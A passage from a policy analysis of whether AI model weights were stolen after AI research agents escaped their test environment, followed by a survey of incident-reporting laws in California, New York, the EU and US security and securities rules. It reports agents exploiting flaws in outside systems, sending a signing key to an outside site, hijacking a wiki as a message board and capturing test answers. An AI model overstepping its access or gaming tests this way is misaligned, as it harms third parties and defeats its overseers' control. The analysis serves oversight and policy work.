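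In this case the vulnerability certainly existed and was exploited, so the chance of theft depends on whether the agents could reach the weights and, if so, whether they copied them. Suppose, with invented figures, there was a 20 percent chance that the agents' new rights would have given them access to a store of weights. A human spy with such access might copy the weights half the time, which would make the chance of theft 10 percent. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and copying their own weights would have done little to help them pass. If agents with that access copied the weights only one time in 200, the chance of theft would be 0.1 percent.

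The reassuring figure therefore depends on the agents' motives. The best public evidence about those motives comes from METR and Redwood, whose transcripts end on 13 July. OpenAI says the agents were still pursuing the tests on 19 July, which is plausible because they captured one of the test's answers that afternoon. But no outside researcher has published a study of the agents' reasoning from that day.

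The agents' motive also isn't evidence of an outsider's aims. The agents sent an Artifactory signing key to an outside site, and on 19 July they created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI may have looked for anyone who found the key or the entry points, but the report doesn't describe a search.

The volume of data might settle the matter. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is a 731-megabyte dataset that the agents brought in from Hugging Face. A 1-terabyte model is nearly 1,400 times larger. This shows only what the agents did move, since OpenAI has not published how much their route could carry. If the company has outgoing totals for the research systems from 26 May to 20 July, it could calculate a bound and publish the result without revealing anything about its defences. OpenAI lists detection of unusual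 data volumes among its new protections, so a similar calculation should be easier next time. (It would not cover the separate route that Hacktron's researchers found on 25 July.)

### How companies word a denial

The companies in this affair made several other statements about what had not happened. They differ in what supports them.

| Statement | Window | Who noticed the intrusion | Evidence given | Outside check |
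|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: its software packages and images were "verified clean" | Early to mid-July | Hugging Face | A check of the packages and images | Outside specialists took part in the investigation, but their findings are not public |
| OpenAI: no evidence that any other task used a test image the agents had replaced | From 9 July | OpenAI | It confirmed the replacement and found no later use | CrowdStrike may have checked this |
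| OpenAI: no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond one user's account | 9–13 July | OpenAI | Its own investigation | None known, and the platform is unnamed |
| Modal: its platform was not compromised | From 9 July | Not stated | None given | None known |

"Verified clean", which Hugging Face used for its packages, is the most informative wording because it describes a search and its result. The company could compare the packages with known good versions, so the check would probably have revealed a change. It used the weaker phrase "no evidence of tampering" for public models and datasets, which are far more numerous than the packages.

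The statement about Organization 1 is harder to assess. OpenAI could see what its agents sent to the platform, but presumably not the platform's internal logs. If OpenAI had named the platform, customers could have asked it directly.

Companies sometimes answer "no" when they have only found no evidence. In a Q&A published after the software supply-chain attack of May 2026, OpenAI answered "No" to whether the attack had compromised its products or user data, then said it had found no evidence of this. It answered similarly about malicious programs signed with its certificates. But the attack had affected its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, and a thief with one of those keys could have signed a program that OpenAI had never seen.

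OpenAI's actions were more cautious than its wording. It re-signed its apps with new certificates and told macOS users to update by 12 June or the apps might stop working. The things a company replaces are often a better guide to how seriously it takes a possible theft than its denials. They are a less useful guide when weights may have been stolen, because a company cannot revoke weights.

### Who should investigate

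| Investigator | Access | Incentives | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Every surviving record | They know the systems, but may have to criticise their own managers | What the company decides to publish |
| Hired security firm | Potentially broad, as agreed with the client | Its reputation depends on accuracy, and its income on clients | Often only the client's summary |
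| Invited researchers | Records the company supplies, for a limited time | They want to publish, and to be invited again | Their own report, after redaction |
| Uninvited outsiders | Public traces | They gain attention from new findings and owe the company nothing | Whatever they choose to publish |

A hired firm is the most likely of these to have both the skill and the access to determine whether weights were stolen. But OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and in the United States legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications and preparations for lawsuits confidential, often covers such work. Privilege may help staff speak more freely about mistakes. It generally protects advice and analysis, not the underlying facts, so a company can still publish how much data left its network. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming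 wiki in May*, OpenAI denied claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the wiki incident.

Invited researchers face a subtler pressure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some decisions about wording and redaction were influenced by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their findings, and there is no sign that the pressure changed those findings. It may have more effect on which questions researchers agree to leave out.

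The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. The proposal concentrates on why the agents misbehaved, so someone would still have to investigate what they could access.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to this and would first have to remove credentials and details of flaws. The records would help volunteers such as Wiedermann-Möller, who found a lot with far less data. But they would not show whether an unknown person had entered through the same openings, because that person's actions would be in OpenAI's network and storage logs.

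An examiner could determine whether the weights were stolen, or report that the records cannot show this, without publishing any of these records. The company would have to let the examiner choose which logs to inspect, from the earliest known date of the intrusion to the day the company fixed the last vulnerability. The examiner would check which stores the exposed credentials gave access to, who had read the weight files and how much data had left. The company and the examiner should also agree in advance that the examiner may publish the answer in their own words, even if it is inconclusive.

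## Reporting duties under AI laws

A company whose investigation is inconclusive still has to decide whom to tell. Three laws written for advanced AI models require developers to report serious incidents: California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, both in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the AI Act's requirements in detail. None of the three laws clearly starts a reporting deadline when a company has only found a flaw.

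| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models, probably defined as in California | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| When weight theft counts | If it results in death or bodily injury | Probably as in California | Under the Code, as soon as an unauthorised person has access to the weights |
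| Knowledge required | Discovery of the incident | Reasonable belief that it occurred | Awareness of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 5 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
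| What becomes public | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report | The Code does not require publication of incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California: theft counts only if someone is hurt

California's SB 53 requires companies that have trained a frontier model, or started to train one, to report any "critical safety incident". The full text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes to them and exfiltration, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that knew its complete model had been stolen would therefore have no duty to report the theft under this law if nobody was hurt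 as a result.

The law lists three other kinds of critical safety incident, but they add little to the duty to report stolen weights. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The second is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. A stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe, but the developer would then be reporting it after the harm had occurred.

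The 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and there is no mention of suspicion in the law. Since the injury is part of the incident, the developer has to know that someone accessed the weights and that this access led to the injury. If a foreign intelligence service runs a stolen copy in private, the developer is unlikely to learn either fact.

The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition only helps determine which employees the section protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, so it does not widen the duty to report.

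Two other rules matter more to a company with an unresolved flaw. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't follow it. They also must not make materially misleading statements about how they carry out the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company has logs for only the last quarter of a vulnerability window, an announcement that its protections kept the weights safe would be harder to defend than one that gave the dates the logs covered.

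### New York: a shorter deadline from 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators accepted a rewrite. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she first proposed a text nearly identical to California's law, and legislators won back some stricter rules. The amending bill, S8828, became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026).

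The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed covered theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them, even if nobody was injured. The event only had to give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds that this includes some key definitions. California's injury condition therefore probably applies in New York too, but a company should confirm that in the enacted text before relying on it.

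Sources differ on when the 72 hours begin. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsor says that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which the period begins when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company may formally determine that a theft occurred weeks after an investigator first reasonably believes it did, so a cautious company would count from the belief.

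The RAISE Act applies to models developed or operated in New York and exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face additional requirements. A report contains the same four items as in California, according to IRMI: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The attorney general can seek penalties, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services is also responsible for enforcing the act, but private parties cannot sue under it. The maximum penalties were originally ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

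As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to have replaced these state rules or to require AI developers to report stolen weights specifically. The Trump administration wants a single national law instead of separate state ones, and Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentions a report that the White House may consider an independent regulator for AI models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of SB 53's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

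### The European Union: access is enough

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include serious harm to people's health, to property or to the environment (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), but it does not list theft of weights by name.

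It does appear in the Code of Practice. Independent experts prepared the Code, and developers can choose whether to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Companies that haven't signed must still report without undue delay, but they can show in other ways that they have done so.

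The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a five-day deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", whether or not anyone is injured. "Self-exfiltration" refers to a model copying itself. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration unusually broadly, as "access or transfer" of weights from their secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor. An intruder who opened the storage area but copied nothing would therefore meet the definition.

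A company could still dispute that it has to report a theft. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own, so the company might argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident. This argument seems weak, because it would make the Code's mention of weight exfiltration almost pointless, and the loss of a very expensive model might itself count as serious harm to property. But the question is open. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

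The Code's five-day deadline also applies if a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a breach. That wording fits cases where a breach is known to have happened and only the model's role is in doubt, such as when a hospital has been hacked and the company suspects its model did it. But a company that finds a flaw usually doesn't know whether there was a breach at all, and it is unclear under the Code whether suspecting one starts the five days.

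Once a company has to report, the Code lets it give approximate start and end dates if evidence is missing, and the company records which information it doesn't yet have. It updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. To resolve the incident, the company must repair the harm "if possible" and deal with the remaining risk, so it can close the case even if a thief still has a copy of the weights. It must keep the information it gathered for at least five years.

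An unresolved flaw could also have to be reported to the AI Office in an update to the company's Model Report, in which signatories explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they protect it. Signatories must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. The Code gives the example of near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company with missing logs can't be sure that its flaw was only a near miss, but a flaw in the protection of the weights may undermine the report's reasoning whether or not anyone exploited it. Signatories must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and the AI Office must receive it within five business days of its approval.

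Companies sometimes report incidents when the rules don't clearly require it. OpenAI filed an EU incident report about a German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. Nothing had been stolen and nobody had shown measurable harm, so no deadline obviously applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Filing a report is meant to carry little legal risk in itself, since the Commission says it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

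### A flaw open for eight months

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code finds and closes a flaw on 1 December 2026. The flaw had been open since 1 April on a server that holds the weights of a released model. The developer has complete logs for the last 60 days, and they contain no sign that anyone used the flaw.

The logs cover 60 days of the 244-day window, or about a quarter. Suppose the base rate of exploitation is 10 percent and the logs would reveal 90 percent of intruders active during those 60 days (both figures are invented). Suppose also that an intruder would have come once, at a random time. The logs would then have a 22 percent chance of revealing an intruder if there was one, and finding nothing would lower the probability of exploitation only from 10 percent to 8 percent. That is high enough to worry about, but hardly enough for a reasonable belief that somebody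 stole the weights.

The table shows what each law would require on 1 December and after each of three possible later discoveries. It assumes that the discoveries happen in 2027, when New York's act applies, and that New York has adopted California's injury condition.

| What the company knows | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a flaw, and the surviving logs show no use | No report | No report; the act is not yet in force | No five-day report; perhaps a new Model Report |
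| An old backup proves that an intruder opened the weight files | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A copy with a matching hash turns up on a stranger's server | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Someone used the stolen copy in an attack that injured people | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 5 days, if it has not already done so |

On 1 December, no law clearly requires an incident report. Each reporting deadline would run from when the company learned of the relevant event, however long ago it happened. If the matching copy turned up on 10 March 2027, the first EU report would be due by 15 March, although the theft might have happened in April 2026. The company would have to give its best estimate of the incident's start date, which could fall anywhere in a period of several months.

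A company that kept its logs for the whole eight months might have found the intruder in April and had to report within five days, while the same company with only 60 days of logs would find nothing and owe no report. A developer that wants to avoid reporting therefore has a reason to keep poor records. California's rules partly address this, because a large developer can face a penalty if it promises better logging in its published framework and breaks that promise.

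### Models that were never released

The model in the example had been released. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it became unclear whether the EU's reporting duty also covers models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the market. The research model that carried out most of the attack was never placed on the market.

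Several people argue, for different reasons, that the law has a gap here. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They want to close the gap, but a company might use the same reading to resist an investigation.

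The Commission rejects this view. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the news agency AFP that the law applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A Commission official was more cautious in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's plans say in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

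The Code gives the Commission some support, since signatories promise to track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". It also generally treats different versions of a model as one model, including the most advanced versions and those with few safety measures. An unreleased version of a model already on sale therefore seems to fall under the Code. The argument is weaker for an entirely new research model, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models it leaves out.

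The Commission's reading also applies more easily to an escaped agent than to a stolen model. An agent that attacks a European website affects the EU market directly. If a thief copies an unreleased model from a server in California, there may be no effect in Europe until somebody uses the copy there, and the developer may never learn of that use.

The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that in October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about that summer's incidents, after deciding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

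California's SB 53 has no such gap, because it applies from the start of training. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally. But the law's injury condition excludes most thefts. If someone stole an unreleased model and nobody got hurt, California would require no report, and the EU's duty to report would be in dispute. A spy may well prefer an unreleased model, since it is likely to be more capable than anything the public can use.

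### Whether unresolved flaws should be reportable

Lawmakers could require a company to report when a flaw exposed its weights and the company can't tell from the surviving evidence whether anyone exploited the flaw. Such a duty would help other companies that run the same software. Suppose five developers used the same storage program, and four had logs for only 60 days. If the fifth had complete logs and found an intruder, the others would have good reason to raise their estimates of the chance that they were also breached. A regulator that received all five reports could tell them about the intrusion without naming any company.

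Intelligence services could also use the reports. A service that notices a large model arriving on a foreign agency's network could compare its size and arrival date with the reported model sizes and window dates to work out whose it is.

Reporting would also bring in outsiders to judge the quality of the search. The Next Web's article on the wiki notes that a reporting regime has an obvious weakness if it depends on the provider noticing the incident first. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had found the wiki activity. Delangue, of Hugging Face, wants a legal duty to publish agents' records, but that would not help if the thief were human. An examiner who saw how little the logs covered could at least tell the company and the government that finding no sign of theft was only weak evidence that none had occurred.

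The main argument against such a duty is that it would produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of a company with an inconclusive search, the chance of theft was 1.4 percent. If that were typical, a regulator would receive about 70 reports for every theft. The AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, according to AFP, and Benifei considers this far too few. Staff who read dozens of false alarms may overlook the report of a real theft, as OpenAI's responders overlooked early signals about its agents.

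The reports could also help attackers. Together they would show which systems hold weights and which periods nobody can check, so spies would want to steal them. California exempts even its current reports from public records requests because they may contain information that could threaten public safety. A regulator could reduce the danger by asking for reports only after the flaw is fixed, and by requesting the dates, models and log coverage instead of the details of the flaw. Other companies may still be running the faulty software then, so coordinated disclosure would need to come before the report.

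Companies might also search less for serious flaws if each one they found led to paperwork and perhaps a lawsuit. This is a real drawback, but a duty to report when evidence is missing would encourage better logging, which present laws discourage. A company with complete logs could rule out most kinds of exploitation and would have nothing to report, while one with 60 days of logs would have to explain the other six months.

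A narrow reporting duty seems worth the burden. It could apply only to flaws that gave a direct path to a frontier model's weights and stayed open longer than the surviving logs cover. The report would be confidential, and the deadline could be a month instead of five days, since there is no known intruder to pursue. New York's legislature came close to such a rule in 2025. Its original definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The eight-month flaw might have met that test even without proof that anyone had used it.

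## Reporting duties under security, privacy and securities law

Hospitals, banks and shops have had to report breaches of personal data for about two decades, often without knowing whether anyone took the data. Model weights are usually not personal data, so a thief could copy a whole model without the owner having to report it under these laws. The laws do, however, include several ways to deal with missing evidence. Laws on software security and investor protection cover more kinds of information, and some of them can apply to weights.

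| Law | What starts the duty | First deadline | Does it reach stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health privacy rule | Improper access to patient data, which counts as a breach unless the holder shows otherwise | 60 days | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Awareness of a breach of personal data | 72 hours | Only if the weights count as personal data |
| US state breach laws | Usually, reasonable belief that someone acquired personal data | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | Hardly ever |
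| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one's product, or of a severe incident | 24 hours | Only through a flaw in a product |
| EU NIS2 directive | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | For some companies, such as cloud providers |
| US CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident occurred | 72 hours | Possibly |
| US securities rules | The company's decision that an incident is material | 4 business days | Yes, for listed companies |

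### A breach unless the holder shows otherwise

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is the hardest on a company with missing evidence. According to *Breach Notification Rule*, a summary by the Department of Health and Human Services, the law presumes that any impermissible use or disclosure of patient data is a breach. The holder must notify unless it shows a low probability that anyone compromised the data, based on at least four factors.

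| Factor | Example from health care | Equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| The kind and amount of data | Names alone, or names with diagnoses | Part of an old model, or all of the current one |
| Who used or received it | Another hospital bound by the same law | A researcher who reported the flaw, or an unknown intruder |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Tests on a recovered laptop show that nobody opened the files | Complete read logs show no unexpected reads |
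| How far the holder has reduced the risk | The recipient credibly promises to destroy the data | Very little, once a copy has left |

HHS adopted the presumption in 2013. Its interim rule had required notice only if the incident posed a significant risk of harm to the patient, and HHS found that some holders had set this threshold higher than it intended. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, which reproduces the official commentary, also quotes a statutory exception for disclosures to someone who could not reasonably have kept the information. A limit on outgoing data could support a similar argument for weights, because an intruder who saw the files but could not get them out would have no copy to run.

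The presumption starts only when the holder knows of an improper use or disclosure. It therefore helps settle whether data left, but not whether anyone exploited a flaw. A hospital that finds a flaw in its server but no sign that anyone used it does not have to presume a breach. The distinction is less clear if the server was open to everyone. Touchstone Medical Imaging, a Tennessee company, at first denied exposing any patient data, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $3 million after one of its servers had let anyone on the internet read patient files.

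The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar rule for companies that keep personal health records, including many health apps. That rule treats unauthorised access as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence that nobody acquired the data or could reasonably have done so. A developer faces a similar problem when an intruder has reached model weights and may have copied them.

### Awareness and reasonable belief

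Under the GDPR, a company has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Finding a flaw does not by itself provide that certainty, and the company may investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin.

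Once the company is certain of a breach, it must notify the regulator unless it can show that the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The board gives the example of a lost USB stick with unencrypted data. The company must report the loss because it is certain that the stick is gone, even if it never learns whether anyone read the data. When someone copies model weights, nothing visibly goes missing, so the company can't be certain of a breach in the same way.

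US state laws also tend to require some belief that a breach happened. In California, a company must notify people if an unauthorised person acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if it reasonably believes this happened. New York's law also covers access without acquisition, and its listed signs of acquisition include indications that someone downloaded or copied the data. A company without logs will find few such indications, so it tends to have no duty to notify under these state laws, whereas the health rule can require it to notify because evidence is missing.

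Weights may sometimes be personal data, since models can memorise parts of their training text. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant, and that regulators must judge this case by case. On this view, theft of some models would be a reportable breach under the GDPR. Hamburg's regulator had argued five months earlier that language models do not store personal data at all.

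More often, the duty to report will come from other data stored near the weights. Inference servers also handle users' conversations, so an intruder who controlled one could probably read both the weights and the conversations. The first public sign of a possible weight theft might therefore be a breach notice about users' conversations.

### What a presumption would mean for weights

Lawmakers could apply the health rule's presumption once a company knows that an intruder had access to its weights. Suppose an intruder controlled, for two weeks, an account that could read a 1-terabyte model, and the company was not logging reads. If half of such intruders copy the weights, as in the earlier examples, the chance of theft is 50 percent. Regulators would not consider that low, so the company would have to report a presumed theft.

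Suppose the company had limited outgoing data from the storage area to half a gigabyte a day. At most 7 gigabytes could have left in two weeks, which is less than even a copy of the weights compressed 100-fold. If the company could prove that the limit was in force and could not be bypassed, it would have rebutted the presumption for theft over the network. Companies would therefore benefit under the presumption from keeping good records and limiting outgoing data.

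A presumption of theft triggered by the flaw alone would be much harder to apply. In the example of the eight-month flaw, the chance of exploitation was still 8 percent after the search. If 30 percent of intruders could have reached the weights and half of those would have copied them, the chance of theft was 1.2 percent. The company might call this low and report nothing, but the figure depends on a base rate the company chose. The presumption would have little effect if the regulator accepted such estimates, but rejecting them would make nearly every serious flaw a presumed theft.

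The presumption should therefore apply only once there is known access to the weights. The narrow reporting duty described earlier is a better fit for a flaw with no known exploitation.

### Telling others about the flaw

Even if a company has no duty to report anything about its weights, others may need to know about the flaw. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling the supplier privately and publishing the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives suppliers 90 days to release a fix.

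Besides installing the repair, other users have to check whether someone attacked them earlier, and their logs expire while they wait. A useful notice therefore includes the earliest version with the flaw and the traces an attack would leave, as Mollema provided for Microsoft's Entra. In the Hacktron case, the developers of the image library did not mark their repair as a security fix, so users had no reason to install it quickly or search their old logs.

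The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this reporting compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, makers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives three deadlines:

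- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

Makers file these reports on a single online platform, so they don't have to notify each national authority separately, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national response team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. It may delay this for security reasons in exceptional cases.

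The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A flaw with no known exploitation therefore falls outside this duty, no matter how dangerous it is or how little the logs cover. The Act's preamble also excludes flaws found through good-faith research, so a break-in like Hacktron's would probably not count. It is less clear whether AI agents can be malicious actors. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, another company's product, but they were trying to do well on a test.

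Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, write that the duty covers exploited flaws that the maker becomes aware of. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes the boundary as "knowledge rather than existence". It adds that reporting is not retroactive and that makers do not have to search their old products. But the duty does apply to products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A maker that first learns this December of attacks on a ten-year-old program would therefore have to report them.

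In 2023 more than 50 security experts objected to an early version of the reporting duty because it would give governments a collection of unrepaired flaws that spies could steal or agencies could misuse. A duty to report every serious flaw would make that collection far larger, which is a good reason to keep the trigger narrow. The Act still lets anyone report other flaws and near misses voluntarily.

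The Act affects most AI developers mainly through their suppliers. A developer counts as the maker of the programs it sells, such as a coding tool that customers install, but its internal storage for weights is not normally a product. If the developer finds evidence that an intruder exploited a supplier's software, it can tell the supplier, which may start the supplier's 24-hour reporting period. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer complaint or a media report can also start this period. One developer's investigation could therefore lead to a warning for other companies that use the same software.

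### Rules for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies do not yet have to report under it. It will apply to many organisations in 16 sectors (Inside Privacy, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*). They will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026).

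These duties depend on a final rule that CISA has repeatedly postponed. In September 2025 CISA planned to publish the rule in May 2026, and by July 2026 it expected to finish in September. It had not published the rule by 4 September and does not appear to have done so since. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, wrote that the rule might be taking shape after public meetings in June.

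CISA's final incident-reporting rule might cover theft of model weights. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA's 2024 proposal covered most organisations in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. It also treated a substantial loss of confidentiality as reportable, whether or not the information was personal. However, the 72-hour reporting period starts when an organisation reasonably believes an incident occurred, and the statute excludes events that threatened a system without harming it. A flaw that may or may not have been exploited would therefore probably not qualify.

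The EU's NIS2 directive is already in force through national laws. It requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. It covers cloud providers, data centres, search engines and social networks, among others, but does not list AI developers. A developer might still fall under it if its paid service counts as cloud computing or its chatbot as a search engine.

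For these digital businesses, a 2024 Commission regulation makes an incident significant if it has caused, or could cause, the theft of the company's own trade secrets. Secret weights should qualify as trade secrets, since their value comes from competitors not having them. Because the rule includes theft that an incident could cause, a company may have to report that an intruder was in a system from which the weights could have been copied, even if it cannot prove copying. The duty applies only if there was an incident, and a flaw that nobody is known to have used is at most a near miss, which companies may report voluntarily.

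### What listed companies must tell investors

The theft of model weights may matter to investors even if no breach law covers it. Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety, as it might if a foreign state had stolen a model.

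An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may or may not have happened, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would lose a tenth of its value if investors learned that someone had stolen its best model. A 1.4 percent chance of theft then has an expected cost of $1.4 billion, or 0.14 percent of the company's value, and few investors would change their minds over that. A 50 percent chance has an expected cost of $50 billion, which they would certainly want to know about. (Courts do not use a fixed percentage, and lawsuits or lost customers can make an incident important even if nobody stole anything.)

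When it adopted the rule, the SEC warned companies not to delay deciding whether an incident is material merely because an investigation is unfinished. If an intruder reached a company's "crown jewels", the company may already know enough to call the incident material. It can leave out facts it does not yet have, but it must say they are missing and add them within four business days of establishing them. An unexploited vulnerability does not trigger the rule, because the SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on a company's systems.

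The SEC tested the limits of its power over such disclosures in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Intruders had used SolarWinds, a software supplier, to reach several federal agencies. In December 2020, two days after learning of the attack, the company told investors that a flaw in its software could potentially let an attacker compromise customers' servers, and that it was still investigating whether anyone had exploited the flaw. The SEC argued that the company already knew someone had.

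In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claim about this announcement, taking into account how early in the investigation the company had written it. He let the SEC pursue its claim that SolarWinds had misled investors with a web page praising its own security practices. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025, but said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a company is safer giving a prompt, incomplete account of an incident than making general claims about its security.

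Companies that were victims of the SolarWinds attack fared worse. One of them, the technology company Unisys, agreed in October 2024 to pay a $4 million penalty. According to the SEC, Unisys had described the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which gigabytes of data had left its network. Unisys neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Google+: three years open, two weeks of logs

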